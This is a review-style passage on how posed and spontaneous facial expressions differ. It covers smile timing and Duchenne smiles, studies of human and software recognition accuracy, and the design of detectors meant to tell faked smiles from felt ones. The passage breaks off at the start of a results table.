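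*The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements* explains that the lower half of each side of the face depends mainly on the opposite half of the brain, and that the two facial nuclei don't communicate directly. One side can therefore move earlier or further than the other. In 2013, Ross and Pulusu filmed people with high-speed cameras and found that posed expressions overwhelmingly began on the right side of the face, while spontaneous ones began more often on the left. The pattern was most stable in the upper face.

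Other results don't fit as well. Schmidt and colleagues found no difference in asymmetry between posed and spontaneous smiles. Guo and colleagues conclude that posed smiles were more asymmetrical, but the opposite seems true from their own figures, because the two lip corners started moving at more nearly the same time in posed smiles and moved more in step. They found no reliable difference in which side led, but at 50 frames a second their cameras would have missed a lead much shorter than a fiftieth of a second. A slow onset also makes the starting frame harder to identify, which could add to the apparent delay in induced smiles.

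In an older study, researchers reported that happy faces were symmetrical and unpleasant emotions asymmetrical. Ekman pointed out that the happy faces in the photographs were spontaneous and the others posed, so the asymmetry might have come from posing rather than from unpleasantness.

These measurements can help researchers compare groups of smiles, and engineers have used them to build detectors. They are of little help with anger, fear or sadness. *Expression Authenticity* describes the timing differences for these emotions as subtle and varying from one emotion to another.

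### The Duchenne smile

The best-known supposed sign of a real smile appears in the cheeks and around the eyes. In 1862 the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne argued that people can pull up the corners of their mouths at will, but that the muscle around the eye contracts only when they feel joy. Ekman revived the idea more than a century later and named the smile after Duchenne. In action units, a Duchenne smile combines AU12, which pulls up the corners of the mouth, with AU6, which raises the cheeks and produces crow's feet.

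The claim depends on AU6 being hard to fake. According to Frank and Ekman, about 20 per cent of people can control it voluntarily. Several teams have since asked people to pose smiles and counted how many of the smiles included AU6. Guo and colleagues report rates of 56 per cent for Schmidt and colleagues, 60 per cent for Gosselin and colleagues, 67 per cent for Schmidt and Cohn, and 71 per cent for Gunnery and colleagues. People who can't activate AU6 on its own may still do so as part of a broad smile, which would reconcile these figures with Frank and Ekman's.

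An experiment by Krumhuber and colleagues gives both of the rates needed to judge AU6 as a sign. Of the spontaneous smiles, 70 per cent were Duchenne smiles, and of the posed ones, 83 per cent were. If a collection contained equal numbers of posed and spontaneous smiles at those rates, the chance that a Duchenne smile was spontaneous would be:

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.83) = 0.46

In that collection, raised cheeks (AU6) would make a smile slightly less likely to be spontaneous. The figures would differ in other samples, but AU6 can't be a dependable sign of enjoyment if most posed smiles contain it.

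AU6 also appears without enjoyment. It occurs in expressions of sadness and pain, and researchers have seen Duchenne smiles in people who were watching unpleasant films or had just failed at a game.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that AU6 accompanies strong smiles. Krumhuber and Manstead had coders rate how far the lip corners rose, on a scale with a maximum of 5. Duchenne smiles averaged 3.11 and other smiles 0.97. Posed Duchenne smiles were stronger than spontaneous ones (3.37 versus 2.85). Lip corners that rise far enough push up the cheeks, so a broad smile is likely to look as though it involves the eyes. Very happy people often smile broadly, which would explain why early researchers found Duchenne smiles in people who reported pleasant feelings.

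Dawel and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Gunnery and Ruben in which observers responded more warmly to Duchenne smiles than to other smiles. Most of the studies it covered used posed Duchenne smiles, so observers were responding to how the face looked, not to a feeling behind it. Natural Duchenne smiles had a larger effect, which suggests that observers also pick up something else, perhaps the timing. A shop assistant who raises her cheeks may make a polite smile more welcome, whatever she feels.

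### The same people posing and remembering

Differences in form between posed and spontaneous expressions matter to an observer only if they change what the observer concludes. Comparing a standard set of posed photographs with a set of spontaneous videos can't show whether they do, because the people, cameras and lighting also differ. Cong and colleagues avoided this problem by recording both kinds of expression from the same people in the same room.

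Researchers filmed 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese adults. Each person described eight events from their own life, one each for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, compassion, love and pride, in enough detail for someone else to understand how they had felt. The participants then showed, without speaking, how they would express each emotion to someone they knew. Afterwards, they watched their recordings and picked the up to five seconds that best represented each expression. The researchers removed the sound.

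Online participants then watched each clip as often as they liked and chose one of the eight emotions. In the first study, 470 Dutch people judged Dutch faces, and in the second, 438 Chinese people judged Chinese faces. Random guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Emotion | Dutch, posed | Dutch, recalled | Chinese, posed | Chinese, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 36.6% | 17.1% | 37.0% | 8.1% |
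| Disgust | 40.8% | 16.7% | 44.2% | 5.9% |
| Fear | 28.2% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| Sadness | 33.6% | 15.3% | 51.6% | 20.2% |
| Joy | 57.4% | 32.3% | 66.8% | 55.9% |
| Compassion | 21.5% | 19.5% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Love | 17.2% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 11.1% |
| Pride | 26.1% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 14.7% |
| All clips | 32.46% | 18.70% | 40.23% | 18.65% |

Dutch observers beat chance by about 20 percentage points when judging posed expressions, and by about 6 when judging expressions the same people made while talking about real past events. For Chinese observers, the margins were about 28 and 6. Most of what made the posed faces recognisable was therefore missing when people talked about real events.

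Negative emotions were easier to recognise than positive ones when people posed them, but harder when people recalled them. Joy accounts for much of the second result. Without it, the recalled positive emotions in the Dutch clips average 17.4 per cent, close to the 16.2 per cent for the negative ones. In the Chinese clips, observers did worse than chance on recalled anger, disgust and fear, so they must have been systematically choosing other answers, perhaps because they saw people smiling as they told their stories.

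In a third study, Dutch and Chinese observers judged clips from both countries. They recognised 33.58 per cent of the posed expressions from their own culture and 24.32 per cent of the recalled ones. For the other culture, the figures were 31.99 and 23.70 per cent. The gap between posed and recalled expressions looks smaller than in the first two studies, largely because the researchers had dropped clips that observers in those studies failed to recognise above chance. They kept 87 per cent of the Chinese posed clips but only 49 per cent of the recalled ones.

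The basic result is solid because it appeared in both countries, the researchers had registered the prediction in advance, and it held when they corrected for observers who overuse an answer such as "joy". It is less clear what the gap measures, for three reasons.

The people in the recalled clips were telling a story, and in some of the selected moments they were speaking, which moves the lips and jaw and can hide or distort an expression. With the sound off, observers also lost the words and tone of voice that listeners normally use. The posed clips lost much less because people had made those faces without speaking and meant them to be understood by sight. The 19 per cent score therefore measures how well observers could read a few silent seconds of a storyteller's face, and friends who can hear the story will do much better.

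The feelings may also have been weak. Dutch speakers rated their emotion's intensity at 7.96 out of 10 during the original event and 5.61 while describing it. The Chinese ratings were 8.40 and 6.73. But weak feeling can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese speakers felt more than the Dutch speakers while describing the event, by their own ratings, and observers recognised their expressions during recall no better.

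Finally, the correct answer for a posed clip is the emotion the person was told to show, while for a recalled clip it is the emotion they were asked to relive. Suppose a shop assistant describes a customer who frightened her last year and laughs at how she hid behind the till. An observer who chooses "joy" may be right about how she feels as she laughs, but the answer is marked wrong because she told the story as her example of fear. Speakers rated only how strongly they felt the emotion they had been asked to recall, so their ratings would not show that she was more amused than afraid.

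The recalled expressions were probably easier to recognise than they would otherwise have been, because people chose their own most representative moments and observers picked from a list of eight answers instead of finding a word unaided. Observers would probably have recognised even less from an average moment of the same conversations without a list. The size of the gap is specific to this comparison, but there is strong evidence that posed expressions make faces seem easier to read than they are. Earlier researchers found a difference in the same direction using other methods, and it also appears with software.

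### Where induced expressions belong

Induced expressions fall between posed and naturalistic ones. They are unprompted, but the person is usually in a laboratory and knows about the camera.

When researchers induce an emotion, they know what film the person saw, can ask what they felt, and can control the lighting. But many emotions are hard to induce. Dawel and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically evoke intense terror in a laboratory, so induced fear is likely to be milder than the fear of someone in danger. Naturalistic recordings can capture much stronger emotions, but often without a report of what the person felt.

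"Induced" also covers very different social situations. The people who watched comedy clips were simply reacting to them, while those in Cong and colleagues' research had to make another person understand their story, which gave them reason to manage their faces. These speakers reported feeling positive emotions more strongly than negative ones during the telling, and the researchers suggest that they may have toned down the negative ones. Results from watching films alone may not carry over to conversation, even though researchers count the expressions in both as spontaneous.

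Everyday behaviour is even harder to sort into "posed" and "spontaneous". Ross notes that children learn to fake, mask and suppress displays of emotion, to exaggerate or tone down a feeling they have, and to show one emotion in the upper face and another in the lower. Someone who laughs a little too loudly at the boss's joke may be both genuinely amused and exaggerating. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* adds that people smile spontaneously at their own thoughts, without any visible trigger.

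The two words mix several questions together. The table separates three of them, using smiles that one shop assistant might give.

| Her smile | Did someone tell her to smile? | Did a researcher arrange the occasion? | Is she pleased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the company website | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| At a comedy clip in a laboratory | No | Yes | Probably |
| At a rude customer | No | No | No |
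| At a colleague's joke | No | No | Probably |
| At a memory, while alone | No | No | Probably |

Researchers can classify smiles by whether someone asked for them or by whether the person felt the emotion, and the choice changes how some smiles are grouped. If they classify by instruction, a polite smile at a rude customer belongs with a smile at a joke, because nobody asked for either. If they classify by feeling, it belongs with a smile posed for a website photograph, because both are put on rather than felt.

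The timings of posed and film-induced smiles don't show which kind a shop assistant's polite smile would resemble. It may start quickly because she chooses to smile, but she has smiled at customers thousands of times, and practice may have made the movement as smooth and gradual as a spontaneous smile. A detector trained to separate smiles made on request from smiles at comedy clips has no polite smiles in its training data, although an employer's camera would record those most often.

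### Why researchers still use posed faces

In their review *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel and colleagues argue for using fewer posed faces. Their main argument is that psychologists have confused three questions: what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately observers infer that feeling, and how observers respond to the look of a face. Pictures of people who were not feeling the emotion can help answer only the third question, but researchers have often called agreement about such pictures "recognition accuracy".

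The review adds that posed pictures may be poor material even for research on appearance. People rated how natural the standard photographs looked, as well as how fake, and were told to count polite smiles and other deliberate everyday expressions as natural. Even so, 47 per cent of the disgusted faces and 42 per cent of the angry ones had average ratings on the unnatural side, compared with 1 per cent of the happy ones. People could therefore react differently to happy and angry photographs because of how natural the faces look rather than because of the emotion.

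Whether a study uses posed or spontaneous expressions can reverse its result. In 1978 LaRusso asked people to judge whether someone on film was expecting an electric shock. People with paranoid schizophrenia did worse than people without it on posed expressions, which is the usual finding, but better on spontaneous ones. Davis and Gibson found a similar reversal for negative emotions in 2000. If posed faces were simply clearer versions of spontaneous ones, both groups should have found the spontaneous faces harder, and the same group should have done better on both kinds.

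Dawel and colleagues give two main reasons why the field has kept using posed pictures. The first is experimental control, because if every face has the same lighting, angle and strength of expression, a difference in people's responses is easier to attribute to the emotion. The second is access. For decades, Ekman's photographs were among the few sets that researchers could easily get, and most laboratories couldn't afford to make their own. Four sources, including Ekman, supplied the pictures for two-thirds of face perception research between 2000 and 2020.

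Both reasons are weaker now that researchers can measure and statistically adjust for differences in angle, lighting and strength of expression, and have many collections of spontaneous expressions. Posed faces remain useful for some purposes, such as studying how people visually process a raised eyebrow, or showing intense terror without having to frighten anyone. For research on feelings, Dawel and colleagues recommend recording people's reports of what they felt and, where possible, physiological measurements along with their faces. Most of the older collections lack these records, and it is too late to ask the people in them what they felt.

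## How much accuracy is lost on spontaneous expressions?

Software recognises spontaneous expressions much less often than posed ones. In the largest direct comparison, one commercial program correctly classified about 70 per cent of posed clips and 45 per cent of spontaneous ones, a loss of about 26 percentage points. Other comparisons give losses from about 10 points to more than 50, depending on the system, the faces and how the correct answers were decided. Happiness is a partial exception, because systems can still find most happy faces, though they also label many other people happy.

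### Comparisons from 2020 and 2021

By 2020, commercial programs had scored between 73 and 97 per cent on standard photographs of posed faces, but researchers had seldom tested them on spontaneous expressions. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) ran eight such programs on 937 short videos. In 467 of these, people posed the six traditional emotions on instruction. The other 470 came from the UT-Dallas collection, which shows students watching a ten-minute film of scenes meant to evoke different emotions. Fourteen people also watched all the videos and labelled each with one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion".

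The people were right 72 per cent of the time. The programs scored between 48 and 62 per cent, averaging 54. The two best programs came close to the people's accuracy on posed videos, but most programs did worse on spontaneous ones.

The spontaneous videos were unevenly split between emotions, with 196 of happiness but only 13 of fear and three of anger, which is too few to conclude much about anger. A program that answered "happiness" every time would have scored 42 per cent. The researchers who compiled the videos also chose the labels, by picking out moments that looked to them like one of the six emotions. The correct answers are therefore observers' judgements, and the test left out moments that didn't look like any of the six.

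The programs made more mistakes on the spontaneous videos than on the posed ones, but for four of the eight, confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better on the spontaneous videos.

In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) ran Facet, the program that had scored highest, on 3,812 clips from nine posed and five spontaneous collections. The accuracy figures given above, 70 per cent for posed clips and 45 per cent for spontaneous ones, come from this test. Guessing among six emotions would score 17 per cent.

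Facet's scores also varied widely within each kind of collection. It recognised 97 per cent of the clips in two posed collections but only 34 per cent in a third, GEMEP, for which actors performed emotional scenarios. On the five spontaneous collections it scored between 26 and 58 per cent. UT-Dallas was the easiest of these, and Facet scored only 10 points lower on it than on the posed collection that Dupré and colleagues had used, so their comparison probably understates the usual loss.

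When 124 people judged a sample of 162 clips, they averaged 65 per cent accuracy, the same as Facet, and like Facet they did better on the posed clips than on the spontaneous ones. The more natural an expression looked to them, the less often they named the intended emotion.

*Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) compared posed studio photographs with stills from films such as *Harry Potter*. The accuracy figures in the table cover only the pictures in which a program found a usable face.

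| Program | Studio photographs | Film stills | Stills with no usable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft) | 81% | 57% | 20% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 79% | 32% | 0.5% |
| FaceReader (Noldus) | 97% | 31% | 74% |

FaceReader could use only a quarter of the stills and labelled about 31 per cent of those correctly, or about 8 per cent of all the stills. Azure labelled about 45 per cent of all the stills correctly. Part of the gap arises because the researchers followed the advice of FaceReader's makers and applied a quality threshold, which discarded stills where the software had not located the face well.

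These losses are large, but the stills show film actors performing. The researchers used them to approximate natural behaviour, and 101 people rated them as more genuine than the studio photographs. The comparison mainly measures how much accuracy is lost with varied lighting, turned heads and less exaggerated acting. It can't show how much is lost on expressions that aren't acted.

### Five spontaneous collections

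In *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions*, Bian and colleagues (2026) used 250 clips, all spontaneous, from five collections. The people in the clips were mostly watching films, and sometimes doing tasks, chosen to evoke particular emotions. Each collection supplied ten clips for each of five emotions, half of men and half of women. The researchers left out anger because the collections had too few examples of it. They took the collection's own label as the correct answer, which for induced expressions is normally the emotion the film or task was meant to evoke.

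The researchers ran the clips through Affdex, the commercial program that Tcherkassof and Dupré had used on hidden-camera recordings. It identified the emotion correctly in 34.4 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

| Emotion | Clips found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 200 other clips | Share of these labels that were right |
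|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 47 | 85 | 36% |
| Surprise | 12 | 21 | 36% |
| Disgust | 12 | 29 | 29% |
| Fear | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| Sadness | 7 | 3 | 70% |

More than half of the correct answers were for happiness. Affdex correctly classified 39 of the 200 clips showing the other four emotions, or 19.5 per cent, which is about the rate expected from random guessing. It answered "sadness" only ten times, but was right in seven of them.

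Affdex also did better on men (40.0 per cent) than on women (28.8 per cent). The difference was clearest for disgust, which it detected in ten of 25 men and two of 25 women. With so few clips, the size of that gap is uncertain.

The test included no posed clips, so estimating the loss requires a figure from other research. Affdex scored 73 per cent on posed photographs in earlier research cited by Dupré and colleagues. The difference of nearly 40 points also reflects the change from photographs to videos, some of them more than two minutes long. Bian and colleagues averaged the program's scores over every frame, so a brief expression in a long clip had little influence on the label.

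### What a "happy" label is worth

Affdex found 47 of the 50 happiness clips, which sounds like a success. But it also labelled 85 of the other 200 clips happy, a false-alarm rate of 42.5 per cent. The share of its "happy" labels that were right was therefore:

47 ÷ (47 + 85) = 0.36

The absence of the label was much more informative. Of the 118 clips that Affdex did not call happy, only three were happiness clips.

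As with scowls and anger, the label is more likely to be right when the emotion is more common. In this test, one clip in five was labelled happiness. Suppose a shop used the program with the same rates of hits and false alarms. If half of its customers were happy, 69 per cent of the "happy" labels would be right, but if only one in 20 were, the figure would fall to 10 per cent. The false-alarm rate would probably change too, since shoppers smile for different reasons than people watching frightening or disgusting films.

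Bian and colleagues calculated how well each action unit predicted Affdex's score for each emotion. For happiness, AU12, the pull at the lip corners, carried 74 per cent of the total weight, while AU6, the raised cheeks of a Duchenne smile, carried only about a tenth. Affdex therefore scored a face as happy mostly because it was smiling, and anyone who knows this can exploit it by smiling on purpose. The program relied almost as heavily on one movement for disgust (the wrinkled nose, 62 per cent) and fear (the raised upper eyelids, 61 per cent).

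The program labelled more than half of the fear and disgust clips "happy", probably because many of the people in them smiled. People sometimes smile at revolting or frightening films out of embarrassment, relief or amusement. Some of the 85 false alarms may have been correct, if the person found the film funny and the collection's label was wrong. We can't tell how many from this test, because the researchers compared the program's answers with the labels and not with people's own reports of what they felt.

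### How current models do

Affdex is an old program, and newer systems may lose less accuracy. Bian, Küster and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Understanding Naturalistic Facial Expressions with Deep Learning and Multimodal Large Language Models* that general AI models which accept pictures have "human-level capabilities" for recognising expressions. Later results are weaker, although many of them come from acted clips.

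*EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on clips from the television comedy *Friends* and a Chinese collection. The clips are largely acted, and the models received the words and sound as well as the picture. Three annotators judged each clip, and an algorithm combined their answers, giving more weight to annotators who seemed more reliable. The main results come from the 800 clips with the most certain combined labels.

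Google's Gemini-3 correctly classified 61 per cent of these clips and Alibaba's Qwen-3 58 per cent, with seven answers to choose from. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 37 per cent. The clips were relatively easy to classify because the performers meant the emotions to be understood and the annotators' labels were clear. There is little reason to expect the models to do better on the silent face of someone who isn't trying to communicate.

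General models without extra training also do worse than specialised video networks on DFEW's film clips, according to the survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025).

Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Chehre*, also used posed clips to test commercial models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, in July and August 2026. University students acted out 40 emojis, and software transferred their movements to synthetic faces. About 30 other students rated each clip. Their agreement on the best label was only 0.305, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the researchers also tested whether a model could reproduce the spread of opinions. That is a reasonable goal for predicting how people will interpret a face. But the students who acted out the emojis didn't need to feel anything, so the test can't measure how well a model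 recognises feelings.

The newest results on spontaneous expressions come from tests on children's faces. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) used the same procedure to test five networks, including OpenFace 3.0, that others had trained on AffectNet's web photographs.

| Material | Accuracy of the five networks |
|---|---|
| Posed studio photographs | 66–96% |
| More varied portraits, with mouths open or closed | 49–64% |
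| Spontaneous videos | 30–42% |

The spontaneous videos showed children reacting to material meant to evoke an emotion, and each clip had a single label. Always answering "happy" would have scored 34 per cent, and the best network beat that by only about 8 points. In a second collection of spontaneous videos, the researchers measured how often a network gave a higher score to a clip that showed a given emotional state than to one that did not. Guessing would be right half the time, and the networks averaged between 54 and 62 per cent.

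The networks analysed single frames, and the researchers took a majority vote over each clip. Most frames in these clips show a neutral face or a face in transition, so a system designed for video might do better. But using only the frame with the largest facial movement did not help, because the largest movements came from talking and turning the head.

### Losses from changing the collection

When researchers move a system from posed clips to spontaneous ones, they usually also change the cameras, the people filmed and the people who chose the labels. A cross-dataset test runs a system on a different collection from the one it was trained on. If both collections contain the same kind of picture, researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost without any switch from posed to spontaneous expressions.

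In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three networks separately on each of three collections of web photographs (AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW), then tested them on all three collections. The table gives the accuracy of POSTER++, the most accurate of the networks.

| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
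| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

The network trained on RAF-DB scored 92 per cent on that collection but was right about only roughly half the pictures in the other two. Another network, DAN, fell from 76 per cent on RAF-DB to 37 per cent on ExpW. Averaged over all three networks, accuracy was 71 per cent when training and test pictures came from the same collection and 53 per cent when they did not.

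So changing the collection alone lowered accuracy by about 17 points, even though all the pictures came from the web. Some of the loss in posed-to-spontaneous comparisons probably also comes from the change of collection. The size of the drop varies so much between pairs of collections that subtracting 17 from 26 would not give the loss due to spontaneity.

The same effect can make spontaneous faces look easy. *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025) describes a system that scored 92.7 per cent on BP4D-Spontaneous, a collection of 41 people reacting to a series of tasks. Affdex, which was trained on other material, correctly identified only 34 per cent of the BP4D clips in the test by Bian and colleagues. The two tests differed in other ways, including the emotions and the kind of images. But each emotion in BP4D goes with a particular task,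 so a system trained on the collection may partly learn how people behave during that task. The 2025 paper also reports a transfer test, in which the system was trained on posed faces and run on BP4D, but the test covered only happiness and disgust, which is far easier than choosing among six or more emotions.

### Posed pictures in the training data

Researchers often blame the loss on training data. A network trained on exaggerated expressions may fail to recognise restrained ones, and even collections of web photographs contain many posed faces.

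In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined pictures from two datasets that engineers describe as "in the wild". They judged 46.5 per cent of 381 pictures from AffectNet and 35.3 per cent of 380 from RAF-DB to be posed. They took equal numbers of pictures for each emotion, so these percentages don't describe the full collections, in which happy faces are much more common.

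The researchers' judgements about which faces were posed are debatable. They counted a smile with parted lips as posed if it lacked AU6. In the smile experiment described earlier, 17 per cent of posed smiles and 30 per cent of spontaneous ones lacked it. If smiles with parted lips follow the same pattern, a missing AU6 is evidence that a smile is spontaneous.

For other expressions, the auditors looked for signs of posing: a recognisable actor, a plain single-colour background, or someone gazing straight at the camera under strong artificial light. Actors in a scene are clearly posing. The other clues are plausible but unreliable, because a photographer can catch a real laugh in a studio and a tourist can pose in front of a busy street. The audit is good evidence that "in the wild" collections contain a substantial number of posed pictures, but the exact shares are uncertain.

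The audit also didn't measure how much accuracy systems lose by training on posed pictures, and other results suggest that such training only partly explains why they do worse on spontaneous expressions. Affdex's developers trained it on a large collection of spontaneous reactions to videos, and it still did badly on spontaneous clips. In the tests by Hallmen, Kampa and André, a network called EmoNet scored 96 per cent on posed studio photographs of children but 59 per cent on AffectNet's test pictures, the same kind it was trained on. Full-strength posed expressions seem to be easy for almost any system, whatever its training.

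### Weak and blended expressions

Spontaneous expressions are often subtle, and software recognises subtle expressions poorly. Dupré and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yitzhak and colleagues tested Facet's predecessor, CERT, on strong, stereotypical expressions and on subtle ones that departed from the prototypes. The software recognised 89 per cent of the strong expressions and 21 per cent of the subtle ones, while people recognised 88 and 79 per cent respectively.

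None of those expressions were spontaneous, so the 68-point drop came from their form alone. People's accuracy fell only slightly, which shows that the subtle faces still contained enough information to identify the intended emotion. The program did not use this information, so better software could in principle recover this part of the loss.

Bian and colleagues looked for the same effect in spontaneous clips. They scored each clip for prototypicality (how closely it matched a standard pattern of action units), complexity (how much of the face moved and how strongly) and ambiguity (how far it suggested several emotions at once). Accuracy was 26 percentage points higher when prototypicality was one standard deviation higher, 7 points higher for the same increase in complexity, and 13 points lower for the same increase in ambiguity. Most clips were far from the standard patterns, and the prototypicality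 score averaged only 9 per cent of the score for overall facial activity.

The result is partly circular, because the researchers calculated these scores from Affdex's own output. If the program detects a smile and uses smiles as its main evidence for happiness, a clip with a high prototype score for happiness will almost automatically be labelled happy. Krumhuber and colleagues have the same problem with Facet, for which prototypicality explained 26 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Their comparison is still informative about the faces, since posed clips averaged 51 on their prototype scale and spontaneous ones 34.

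### Moving heads and open mouths

People who are posing usually look at the camera and keep still. In the 14 collections that Krumhuber and colleagues compared, the spontaneous clips tended to show smaller faces that turned and moved more. Tilted heads and movement across the picture were both associated with lower accuracy. A better camera position or tracker could reduce these recording problems without any progress in recognising emotion.

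Hallmen, Kampa and André found that their five networks correctly identified the emotion in 69 per cent of children's portraits with closed mouths and 46 per cent of those with open mouths. After they adjusted for the different mix of emotions in the two groups, the gap was 10 to 21 percentage points. All five networks tended to classify an open mouth as surprise, whose prototypical expression includes a dropped jaw. They labelled 56 per cent of the frightened faces as surprise and only 38 per cent as fear. People constantly open and close their mouths when they speak, so a network with this bias will mistake some ordinary speech for surprise.

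### Uneven classes

People upload more happy and neutral photographs than frightened or disgusted ones, so a network trained on web pictures has far fewer examples of the rarer emotions to learn from. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on those emotions. When Jamróz and colleagues trained and tested POSTER++ on ExpW, its accuracy was 73 per cent, but its average F1, which counts each emotion equally, was only 50 because the network did poorly on anger, disgust and fear.

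An uneven mix of emotions in a test set also distorts the measured loss of accuracy. A spontaneous collection with many smiles, such as UT-Dallas, raises the score of any system that recognizes happiness well. That advantage mostly disappeared when Bian and colleagues used equal numbers of clips for each emotion. Two tests of the same program could therefore give quite different losses even if its accuracy on each emotion were the same in both.

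Performance can also differ between groups of people. Khan and Stinson tested two networks, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, on portraits that annotators had sorted by perceived race. Of the faces that the networks gave a negative label, such as anger or sadness, 23 per cent were smiling among people perceived as White, 33 per cent among people perceived as Black and 38 per cent among people perceived as Southeast Asian. They did not establish whether the mix of faces in the training data caused this difference.

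### Labels that do not match feelings

For spontaneous clips, a poor choice of ground truth lowers the score of even a perfect system. Suppose films meant to evoke emotions such as disgust succeed with 70 per cent of viewers, while the rest are amused or bored. If the intended emotions were used as the ground truth, a system that identified every viewer's feeling correctly would score only 70 per cent, because the labels would be wrong for the other 30 per cent.

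Nobody knows how large this effect was in most of the tests above. It applies most directly to the clips that Bian and colleagues used, where the labels depend on the emotion each film was meant to evoke. In UT-Dallas, the makers chose clips by how the faces looked, so the labels match the visible expressions more closely but are weaker evidence of what people felt. This may help explain why Facet was more accurate on UT-Dallas than on the other spontaneous collections.

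Labels also differ between groups of annotators. Jamróz and colleagues found that ExpW contains many faces labelled neutral, and that POSTER++, after training on ExpW, overused "neutral" on AffectNet. They conclude that the typical face for a given emotion varies between collections, partly because each team followed its own conventions. A network that has learned one team's conventions well can therefore be scored as wrong on another team's labels.

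### What reduces the loss

The benefit of the obvious remedy, training on spontaneous faces, is hard to measure. The 92.7 per cent score on BP4D shows how much a system can gain from examples that resemble the test, and Affdex's 34.4 per cent shows that spontaneous training data doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. To isolate that benefit, researchers would need to train the same network once on posed faces and once on an equal number of spontaneous ones, then test both versions on a third collection.

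The evidence is better for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples like those it will meet. Hallmen, Kampa and André retrained only each network's last layer, which turns the embedding into emotion scores. Retraining it on pictures of a few dozen children raised accuracy by 13 to 28 points on the two largest collections of children's portraits. The networks had evidently been extracting useful information from children's faces, but the last layer had turned it into inaccurate scores because it was adjusted to adults.

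The improvement did not carry over to other datasets of children's faces. It was also found on portraits, so it is not evidence that the same simple fix would work on spontaneous video.

On the mostly acted clips of *EmoS*, fine-tuning raised Qwen-3's accuracy from 58.0 to 70.3 per cent. The model recognised 83 per cent of neutral clips after training, up from 43 per cent, which added about 15 points to its overall accuracy because neutral clips made up more than a third of the test. Its recognition of disgust rose from 19 to 70 per cent but added only about 2 points because disgust was rare. Its recognition of happiness fell from 79 to 53 per cent, which lowered overall accuracy by nearly 7 points. Guo, Liang and colleagues drew the training and test clips from the same dataset, so the model may have learned their annotators' habits as well as something general about emotion.

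Soft labels mainly improve a system's confidence scores. On the most disputed film clips in Wang and colleagues' tests, the gap between confidence and accuracy was a quarter as large for a system trained on annotators' vote counts as for ordinary systems. Bian and colleagues recommend soft labels for spontaneous expressions too, but did not test them. If the benefit carried over, a program would still mistake some frightened smiles for happy ones, but it would give those answers a lower probability, so a user could set them aside.

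## Can software tell a faked expression from a felt one?

Software can often separate posed expressions from induced ones, and in some experiments it has been much more accurate than people. The best systems correctly classify about 89 to 94 per cent of the smiles in the largest collection, and a detector of faked pain reached 85 per cent. The winners of a 2017 contest on six emotions reached only 67 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

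In most of these experiments, people faked expressions because a researcher asked them to. For the "felt" expressions, researchers mostly used a film or ice water to produce the feeling. A detector that scores well has learned to distinguish those two situations. Its labeling a smile as faked doesn't show that the person meant to deceive anyone.

### How a detector works

Most detectors use video, because posed and spontaneous expressions differ most clearly in their timing. Khan and Stinson wanted to sort still photographs into posed and spontaneous, but they found no established method and had to devise their own.

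Hasan, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *HadaSmileNet*, describe a set of measurements for smiles that Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had developed. A program locates 478 points on the face in every frame and keeps 11 of them, around the eyes, cheeks, nose and lip corners. It corrects for the angle and size of the head, then calculates one number per frame for the lips, one for the eyelids and one for the cheeks. The number for the lips is:

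D_lip = (distance from M to left lip corner + distance from M to right lip corner) ÷ (2 × width of the mouth in the first frame)

M is the midpoint between the lip corners in the first frame. Suppose a shop assistant's mouth is 50 millimetres wide at rest. Each corner is 25 millimetres from M, so D_lip is 25/50, or 0.5. If each corner is 31 millimetres from M at the peak of her smile, D_lip is 31/50, or 0.62. Over the whole smile, the values form a curve that rises, levels off and falls.

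The program divides the curve into onset, apex and offset, and takes 25 measurements of each phase for each of three regions (the mouth, eyes and cheeks), or 225 in all. They include the phase's duration, the size, speed and acceleration of the movement, and the difference between the left and right sides of the face. A classifier then learns from labelled clips which combinations of measurements go with posed smiles. These can include combinations across regions, such as a wide smile with little movement in the cheeks.

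Engineers call these measurements hand-built features because researchers chose them. A neural network finds its own, called learned features, but with only a few hundred clips to learn from, it may pick up an accidental pattern in them.

HadaSmileNet uses both learned and hand-built measurements. A network turns the movement of all 478 points into a list of numbers, and the program converts the 225 hand-built measurements into a second list of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a hand-built measurement can strengthen or weaken a learned one. Hasan and colleagues tried 15 ways of combining the lists, and this one did best.

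### Smiles in the UvA-NEMO database

Guo and colleagues measured the timing of smiles in the UvA-NEMO collection, which has 597 smiles induced by funny films and 643 posed ones. A program that labelled every smile "posed" would therefore be right 52 per cent of the time. The table includes some of the scores that Hasan and colleagues compiled for earlier systems.

| System | Features | Accuracy on UvA-NEMO |
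|---|---|---|
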